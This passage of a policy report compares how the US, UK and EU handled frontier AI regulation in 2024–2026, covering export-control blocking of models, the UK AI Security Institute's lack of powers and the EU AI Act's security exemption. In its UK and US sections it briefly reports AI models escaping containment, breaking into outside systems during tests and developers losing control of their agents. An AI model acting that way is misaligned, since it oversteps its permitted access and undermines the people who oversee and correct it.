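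Other statutes would not have helped much. The Treasury has restricted some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, but that act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Putting the models on the control list would have been more orderly, but the administration had dropped the entry for model weights a year before, and even that entry would not have covered customers.

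Legion Legaltech, a small company, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court much less reason to decide the case.

### The case for calling it licensing

Critics on both the left and the right describe what happened in June as de facto licensing, meaning that developers need the government's consent to release a model although no statute requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank friendly to the technology industry, said that Trump's voluntary testing order had in reality set up an involuntary approval regime, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but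 argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic, and that a programme backed by a threat is "voluntary" only in name.

An earlier Just Security essay on the June executive order expressed less concern, arguing that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute and that courts would immediately stop any attempt. This was probably right about a formal system, but the administration never built one, and neither developer wanted a long court fight. Anthropic obeyed the order at once and negotiated. As Chatham House noted, two of the country's most powerful technology companies were also close to a stock market listing, which made it a bad time for a dispute with the Commerce Department.

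"Licensing" seems a fair word for those few weeks, when officials decided who could use two companies' best models and when everyone else could. It is less clear that the word describes a lasting system. A licensing system applies a standard to every similar product, but in June the government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggested that officials were less frightened by Fable than angry with Anthropic over its limits on military use. Defence Secretary Hegseth gave that view some support when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company.

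Fear of the models' hacking abilities explains the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI better than a grudge does, since OpenAI had no quarrel with the Pentagon and faced a similar restriction two weeks after Anthropic. The quarrel may explain why Anthropic got a letter with penalties while OpenAI got a request. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of rules. Without rules, a president could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and keep it from the other's, and nobody outside would know.

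National security arguments had now led to a federal power to block a frontier model, and officials had used it, which safety arguments had never achieved. But the power was a poor version of what safety advocates had asked for. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to stop dangerous releases, with protection against favouritism. Lutnick's order had no published test or standard and no way to appeal.

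### Whether June pushed Congress to act

Many people concluded that Congress should write a proper procedure. Anthropic asked for one in its statement on the night of the shutdown, and Rozenshtein did so three days later. The Center for American Progress wanted hearings, disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department about what appeared to be a "significant new application of export control authorities". Several senators later asked the administration for details of its testing framework.

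The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure and the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme show that the bills did change, but the order was not the only reason. Amodei's essay came before the order, and the containment failure at OpenAI in July gave legislators a separate reason to want the power to stop a model.

Oversight moved more slowly. In August the Center for American Progress was still asking for a first round of hearings on the order and on GPT-5.6. The export hearing that drew national attention, in December, was about Nvidia's chips. The AI Overwatch Act's remote access provision concerns Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad. If the act becomes law, Congress will have addressed foreigners who rent the hardware but not settled whether a foreigner who asks Fable a question has received an export.

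## The British record: a security institute without a frontier AI law

Lutnick's June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, including most staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test it. They had never had a legal right to see the model. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 ministers had not published even a draft bill.

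### The white paper and the Bletchley summit

British policy at first addressed AI in general rather than frontier models. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper asking existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles in their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a report by a House of Commons committee, lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Fairness and redress therefore had the same standing as security. The principles were not legally binding. Ministers expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of them, but never did.

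Sunak relied much more on security that October, a week before he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's transcript, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that developers should not be "marking their own homework", partly because only governments could properly assess risks to national security. That argument could have supported a legal duty to hand models over for testing, but Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The state would instead build its own expertise, starting with a £100 million taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

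At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A smaller group of governments also agreed with the leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force, and some companies did not keep to it. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in the spring of 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

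### The promised bill

Labour won the election that July. Its manifesto had pledged binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The King's Speech two weeks later was vaguer, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

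Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute independence from his department. The Guardian reported the following February that ministers had put the bill off, partly to align with the new Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and it would not be ready for the next King's Speech.

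That speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). None was an AI bill, though one of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would relax some safeguards for firms that try out AI products in a controlled setting (Figueiredo, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, 2026).

The timing is evidence that a security argument plus a frightening event is not enough to produce a bill. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 28 April Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told the defence institute RUSI that it had long argued that "technology is a defining feature of national security" (Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). The Mythos announcement helped bring Obernolte and Trahan together on a draft in Washington, but the legislative programme that British ministers published two weeks after Kendall's speech contained no frontier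 AI bill. Much of that programme must have been settled before April, though, and ministers had other opportunities later in the year.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

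On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He said controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, which he wants to end with a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. He also disclosed that AI tools had helped attackers target the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems (ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He offered four principles for Britain itself, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to new laws, as Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

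Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed one, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### From safety institute to security institute

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He dropped its focus on bias and freedom of speech and gave it a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how offenders use AI for fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse images. The institute would also work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

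Kyle's two reasons were that the institute would protect people from those who use AI against the country's institutions and way of life, and that public confidence in AI would help the economy grow. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. A department that wanted developers' cooperation and investment had reason to concentrate on dangers they already acknowledged.

American politics probably affected the timing. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But the British institute changed its name four months before the American one did, and some of the pressure was domestic. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee had concluded that the government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.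 It wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term "security and societal risks", according to the legal technology society SCL. Kyle followed the advice on security, but by removing bias from the institute's work he went against at least part of the advice on societal risks.

The new name brought no new powers. The institute is part of a government department, and Parliament has never passed an act to establish it. It cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. It has more than 100 technical specialists and a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but noted that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents.

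Events in the autumn of 2026 supported the committee's point. In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to a report relayed by Reuters (2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

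British ministers spent weeks negotiating with the companies and with Washington. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had kept its access and was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported the same assurance about OpenAI and Anthropic. An American security argument had interrupted a British safety measure for several weeks, and Britain had no law it could use to insist on access.

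In his October speech Narayan argued that institutions matter as much as statutes, comparing the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but the state lacked the means to enforce them. The comparison also weakens his argument, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave its four inspectors the power to enter mills and make rules for their owners. The AI Security Institute has the experts but neither power.

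### What Parliament considered instead

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the only general AI bill to pass either House. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, written principles like those in the white paper into law, and required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. He argued for it mainly on grounds of public trust, fairness and innovation. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed days later when Sunak called the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but without the government's support it made no real progress and lapsed again when the session ended in 2026. Private members' bills usually fail this way, so the outcome is little evidence of how well his arguments worked.

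The government did legislate on AI-made sexual images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a sentence of up to five years. That November the government added a power to authorise developers and child protection charities to test whether a model can produce such images. Testers had previously risked committing an offence if the model did. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which contains AI provisions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A separate act in 2025 made it an offence to create sexual images of adults without their consent, including with AI.

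Ministers defended these laws as protection for children and women. Their case did not depend on foreign enemies or national survival, although the institute's criminal misuse team works on the same offences. The clearest statutory support for testing AI models in Britain concerns child abuse, and it permits testing but does not require it.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main bill that ministers justified on national security grounds. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that introduced it on 12 November, said it would "deliver a step change in our national security" as well as protect public services and the economy. It would extend existing cybersecurity duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and speed up the reporting of serious attacks. In the Commons, the minister Ian Murray opened with a cyberattack that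 did not require frontier AI. On 3 June 2024 in south-east London, criminals attacked a company that runs blood tests for hospitals (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

The bill became a vehicle for AI rules late in its passage, much as the NDAA did in the United States. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September 2026 ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. In October, after models from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests, Narayan told MPs that the government was looking at how the bill could deal with "loss of control risks", for example through reports of near misses. He called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", as quoted in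 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026).

The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest measure to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, Britain could acquire much of what a frontier AI law would contain without a dedicated bill, although the powers would have little effect until ministers write the regulations and developers abroad obey them.

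Industry objected in advance to anything "heavy-handed". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks also said that the effect of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). For instance, a hospital could report that an AI agent had damaged its systems while the agent's developer had no duty to report anything.

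| Proposal | Main argument | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for the most powerful models | Public safety | No bill published |
| Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Trust, fairness and innovation | Passed by the Lords in 2024; lapsed twice |
| Offences for AI-made child abuse images | Child protection | Law |
| Offence of creating sexual images of adults without consent | Protection of women | Law |
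| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with AI amendment | National security and public services | In the Lords when ministers tabled the amendment in October |

The security argument does not explain the AI laws that Parliament passed. It mattered more for incident reporting, which had no other route into British law, but even there the amendment was a response to American companies losing control of their own agents.

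### Defence advice without a defence bill

British defence advisers had no equivalent of the NDAA. Parliament renews the Armed Forces Act every five years, but the act mostly concerns discipline and service life. Governments make military AI policy by publishing papers.

A special House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and give Parliament a larger part in these decisions. In its February 2024 reply, the government refused to adopt a definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon go out of date. It restated the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that it had made with the United States and France in 2022, but did not offer to put it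 into law.

Britain is in the position the Pentagon was in before Congress began asking for reports on Directive 3000.09. Human control over weapons is official policy, which a defence secretary could change without a vote. Peers used a defence inquiry to ask for stricter rules, which shows that defence advice need not favour speed, but they had no bill to attach their advice to.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 was closer to the NSCAI's approach. Three outside reviewers, led by the former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, wanted the armed forces to use much more AI and autonomy. They proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors to weapons across the services by 2027, and a fund for defence AI. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. None would regulate companies that sell AI to the public, but the reviewers' task was to plan the armed forces, so this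 doesn't show that they opposed such rules.

### Explanations for the missing bill

Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest of the usual explanations. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) covers the legislation that Burnham inherited after the change of government, and a new prime minister does need time to settle a programme. But ministers control the timetable, and since 2024 they have found room for a long crime bill, a cyber bill and a bill to relax rules for companies. They could also have fitted in a short bill on a handful of developers if they had wanted one.

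The copyright dispute explains more of the delay in 2025. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers protested, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to make developers disclose what they had used. Ministers got that bill through in June 2025 only after promising further reports on AI and copyright. Any AI bill would have given peers another chance to add such amendments, so ministers had good reason to wait, and Kyle's decision to combine safety with copyright made the bill slower to write. But the dispute began after the government had left an AI bill off its list for the July 2024 King's Speech, and Reynolds did not mention copyright among the reasons Constantin reports.

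Governments of both parties wanted AI investment throughout this period. In January 2025 Starmer adopted a plan to expand data centres and spread AI through the economy. When MPs debated AI safety that December, the minister who replied soon turned to "AI growth zones" and computing power for researchers (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)). In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further package, promising opportunities "in every postcode" (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Because this desire for investment was constant, it explains the governments' general reluctance to legislate better than it explains why Labour first promised a bill and then dropped it.

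Growth can also be used to argue for regulation, as the Commons business committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, did in November 2026. Its members said that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, which Narayan had also told MPs, according to a UK Parliament transcript. They put the potential gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. They identified ten gaps in British law, including powers to see models, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop deployment, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. These cover most of the nine measures. The committee's proposals on AI safety are the most complete from any British parliamentary committee, and although it cited a warning from the head of MI5 about rogue actors, its argument for them was mainly economic.

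Alignment with Washington best explains the position since early 2025. The Guardian's account of the first delay matches the dates, and by December 2026 a minister was giving a version of it in public. Reynolds warned that if Britain legislated, it might lose "access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that officials also feared creating a regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American tools. This security argument against a safety law differs from the American one about losing a race with China. Britain has few frontier developers of its own to hold back. It depends on foreign companies, and its ministers want to keep seeing what those companies build so they can defend against it.

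American politics can't fully explain why Britain has no frontier AI law. Sunak declined to legislate while Joe Biden was president and American officials were demanding reports from developers. Just after Trump won the 2024 election, Kyle promised to legislate within a year, so he did not yet see the result as a reason not to.

One difficulty with the access argument is that the White House interrupted British testers' access in September 2026 even though Britain had no frontier AI law. Staying voluntary may have helped ministers negotiate the return of that access. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The companies do comply with California's binding law, though that law requires them only to publish and report, and leaving California would cost them far more than leaving Britain. Whether Byrne or Reynolds is right depends on whether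 a developer would give up British customers rather than submit a model for testing, and whether the White House would allow it to submit one, neither of which any British government has tested.

The security services also disagree with Reynolds about what the danger requires. In the week before he spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, without saying whether the law should require it.

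## The EU record: safety law built on product and rights law, with security taken out

The European Union has already passed the kind of law that Reynolds said Britain could not risk. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 binds any developer that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the leading American developers have kept selling there. Supporters argued for it mainly on grounds of product safety and people's rights, and mostly left national security out.

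The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests on two treaty articles, one that lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders, and one that covers the protection of personal data. The EU therefore regulates AI much as it regulates lifts and toys, by making a company show that its product meets set requirements before selling it. The act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For "high-risk" uses, such as deciding whom to hire, lend to or investigate, the company must manage the risks, check its data for bias, keep records and let a person oversee the system.

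Protection against discrimination is central to the European law, though it never reached a markup in the US Congress. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) found that EU policy texts centre on high-risk classification and fundamental rights. Nobody had to name an adversary to get these rules passed. But the same arguments might not have worked in Washington, because most European parties already accepted this kind of product regulation and the Commission wrote the first draft.

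### Article 2(3) and the spread of the exemption

Article 2(3) of the AI Act is a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military and security uses from a law. The table tracks this exemption and the rule on police use of live facial recognition through the negotiations.

| Stage | Uses left out of the act | Police use of live facial recognition in public |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Exclusively military | Banned, with three exceptions |
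| Council draft, November 2021 | Exclusively military or national security | Exceptions slightly wider |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence and national security | Banned, with exceptions |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Exclusively military | Banned |
| Final act, 2024 | Exclusively military, defence or national security, whoever carries them out | Banned, with three exceptions |

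The national security exclusion first appeared in a draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) justified it by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security for the member states. The draft also widened the military exclusion by removing the Commission's limit to uses under the EU's common foreign and security policy, on the grounds that international law was the better framework for rules on lethal force.

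Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, obtained minutes of the private meetings where EU ambassadors prepared the Council's position. On 18 November 2022, France's ambassador said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, among them Italy, Sweden, Finland and Hungary, backed France at a later meeting. The exclusion's wording had already been in the draft for a year, so France looks less like its source than the title suggests. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemptions to "the will of a number of Member States". Ministers adopted the position on 6 December, and the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), presented the exclusion as a clarification of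 scope.

Civil society groups had tried to stop this. In March 2022, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), proposed an amendment to align the act's scope with the EU's commitments on fundamental rights. Parliament kept the Commission's narrower exclusion in its own position, then gave way in the final talks. A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

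Parliament did get the word "exclusively" restored in the final act after the Council's 2022 version had dropped it. So if a company sells the same face-matching system to an intelligence service and a police force, the police version has to meet the act's requirements.

In arguing for the exemption, the governments disputed who has the power to make rules. Unlike those who made security arguments in Congress, they did not need to show that AI threatened the state or that regulation would help an enemy. The treaty clause they relied on is older than the debate about AI, and they would very likely have invoked it even if nobody had called AI a national security issue.

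### Whether national security switches off EU law

The treaty clause exempts less than the governments implied. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that the EU's Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. Its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment concerned national rules that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, partly for intelligence services. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The court held that the exemption covers only what the state does by itself. When a government puts duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and judges can review the measure.

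Article 2(3), by contrast, exempts national security uses "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers the private contractors that the court had kept within EU law. Vogiatzoglou notes that governments had tried to put nearly the same wording into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021. She thinks the AI Act's version arguably contradicts the case law, which ranks above ordinary legislation.

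That may go too far, because the court was interpreting a privacy directive that already applied to phone companies, whereas legislators writing a new act can usually decide what it covers. They had no obvious duty to regulate the software that spies use. A court asked about Article 2(3) would more likely read it narrowly than strike it down.

The exemption also lifts only the AI Act's requirements. If an intelligence service relies on personal data that a private company collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The act itself still covers police and public security uses, as explained in the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. A developer with both exempt and covered customers would therefore have to build two versions or make one that complies, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version would often be worth building. She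 suspects the exemption may serve "more as a power play" than as a rule that anyone uses much.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes a lawyer who says that the act covers a military system as soon as anyone uses it for civilian purposes, even briefly. But the system will not have gone through the assessment the act requires, and its developer may have trained it on classified data that a civilian regulator cannot inspect.

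Officials also have to decide which activities count as threats to national security. The court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state against activities that could seriously destabilise it, such as terrorism. Public security covers the more general and permanent risk of serious crime. The two overlap in practice because the EU has its own laws on terrorism and cyberattacks, and intelligence services increasingly work with the police. A government that wanted to avoid the AI Act could describe a border control system as national security. Until a case reached the court, the Commission and national authorities would have to decide whether to object.

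### Live facial recognition

Because the act covers the police, governments had to win exceptions for them one at a time. The Commission proposed to ban police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in any of 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or independent authority would normally have to approve each use, and police could use the technology only in countries that had passed a law permitting it.

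Slovenia's draft allowed other bodies to use the technology on behalf of the police and slightly lengthened the list of purposes. On 14 June 2023, Parliament instead adopted a position that removed the exceptions, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Police could still search recorded footage under that position, but only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's permission (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

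Euronews (2023) reported that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to restore the exceptions in the same session and lost. The EPP called the Commission's original text balanced and argued that police should be able to use the technology for purposes such as finding a suspect in a serious crime or preventing a terrorist threat. Agence Europe wrote that the attempt surprised other members, because the EPP had already won the right to search recorded footage as part of a compromise.

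Parliament's ban did not survive the final negotiations, which began on 6 December 2023. Spain, which chaired the talks, wanted to finish before the European elections. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and only reached the prohibitions at six in the morning. The final act again has three exceptions, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority to use them.

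The governments did not get everything they wanted either. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary had pushed for a longer list of crimes, and Greece had asked for prisons and border zones to be exempt from any ban. The final list has 16 crimes, half as many as the Commission's, and the sentence threshold rose from three years to four. Security arguments defeated the complete ban that Parliament had added, but they did not steadily weaken the act. Its rules on searching for suspects are somewhat stricter than those in the Commission's first draft.

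Governments got more of what they wanted on other surveillance tools. The act bans software meant to read people's emotions, but only in workplaces and schools, so police and border guards can use it. It bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on a profile of the person. Spain's ambassador had called predictive policing an "important tool". In November 2023 France also asked to keep being able to search for a person by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk.

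Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now monitor climate protests by claiming a national security concern. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, said that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because constitutions and other laws still forbid much of it. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that such laws usually help only after a violation has happened.

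In 2025 Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, which may break the AI Act's ban. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption. A government willing to ignore the act may not need the exemption, though invoking it would give the government a better defence in court.

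### Security risks in the rules for general-purpose models

The act does cover some of the dangers that worry American security officials, through rules that nobody had proposed in 2021. Under Slovenia's draft, releasing a general-purpose AI system would not have triggered any of the act's requirements. A year later the Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to these systems, but left the details to later legislation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same week, and by the following June Euronews reported that the sudden emergence of chatbots had heavily influenced the talks.

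The final act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, among other duties, and sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Three of the nine measures therefore became binding European law in a form that Congress has never passed: pre-release testing, incident reporting and the security of model weights.

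The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It must normally hear the developer first, and the developer can challenge the order in the EU's courts. This power is close to the blocking power that the US government improvised with export controls in June 2026, but it follows a set procedure.

A security argument probably contributed to these rules without being the main reason for them. France, Germany and Italy had argued in November 2023 for letting the developers of such models regulate themselves, out of concern for European companies such as France's Mistral. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, about five weeks after Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, and their use of a computing threshold suggests that they had looked at the American text. But the rules follow risk logic rather than threat logic. They define systemic risk to include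 harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, name no enemy, and give supervision to the AI Office, a civilian body inside the Commission.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, looks much more like a security document. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine:

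- help with making CBRN weapons,
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems,
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model,
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

A signatory writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept, tests the model against it, usually with help from outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, with two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused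 to sign.

The drafters' treatment of discrimination is the best European evidence for critics' claim that security crowds out other kinds of safety. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers only had to consider it. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the act protested to the Commission that this made protection for fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final code still tells developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always examine.

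The drafters had a legal reason, because the act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, simple model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily. Discrimination was also supposed to fall under the rules for high-risk systems. This was a fair answer in 2025, but it weakened in 2026, when the EU postponed those rules.

### The European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons

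An EU defence law limits weapons more strictly than anything in the AI Act. The European Defence Fund, created in 2021 with nearly €8 billion for seven years, pays for military research and development that companies from several member states carry out together. Its regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over target selection and attack decisions in strikes against people. Parliament, which had called for an international ban on such weapons in 2018, pressed for this condition.

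American officials have avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Under Directive 3000.09, an officer's decision to deploy a weapon can count as enough human judgment. The European condition applies to each decision to select and attack a target, but the regulation does not define "meaningful", so much depends on how the Commission assesses applications.

The condition applies only to the fund's own money, so France or Germany can develop the same weapon with its national budget. The rule doesn't cover weapons that attack only radars or empty vehicles, because they don't target humans, and the fund may still pay for defences against autonomous weapons. As with the NDAA, people who wanted a safety rule used a defence law to pass it. Such a rule is easier to pass than one that binds national armies because the EU is restricting only its own spending.

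### The omnibus and the withdrawn liability directive

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus" amendments, and Parliament gave final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first group includes software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Police forces therefore gained more than a year, though security is not among the reasons given in the law's text.

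The official reasons for the delay were practical. According to the recitals, standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies need, and national governments were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Both problems were real. For example, a company that has to prove its hiring software is fair enough needs an agreed way to measure fairness.

The omnibus also made cuts that late standards cannot explain. It softened the duty to train staff to understand AI, simplified registration and took machinery out of most of the act in favour of separate product rules. For these changes, the recitals refer to administrative burden and, in one passage, to competitiveness and innovation. A European Parliament press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026)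 thinks that the act regulates too much and that the omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". She says the omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time.

The EU's omnibus, a law meant to reduce burdens, also banned selling or using AI to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. As in Britain, legislators defended the rule as protection for women and children.

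Developer liability fared worse. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people sue for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, so that victims did not have to prove how the software reached its result. In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and later withdrew it.

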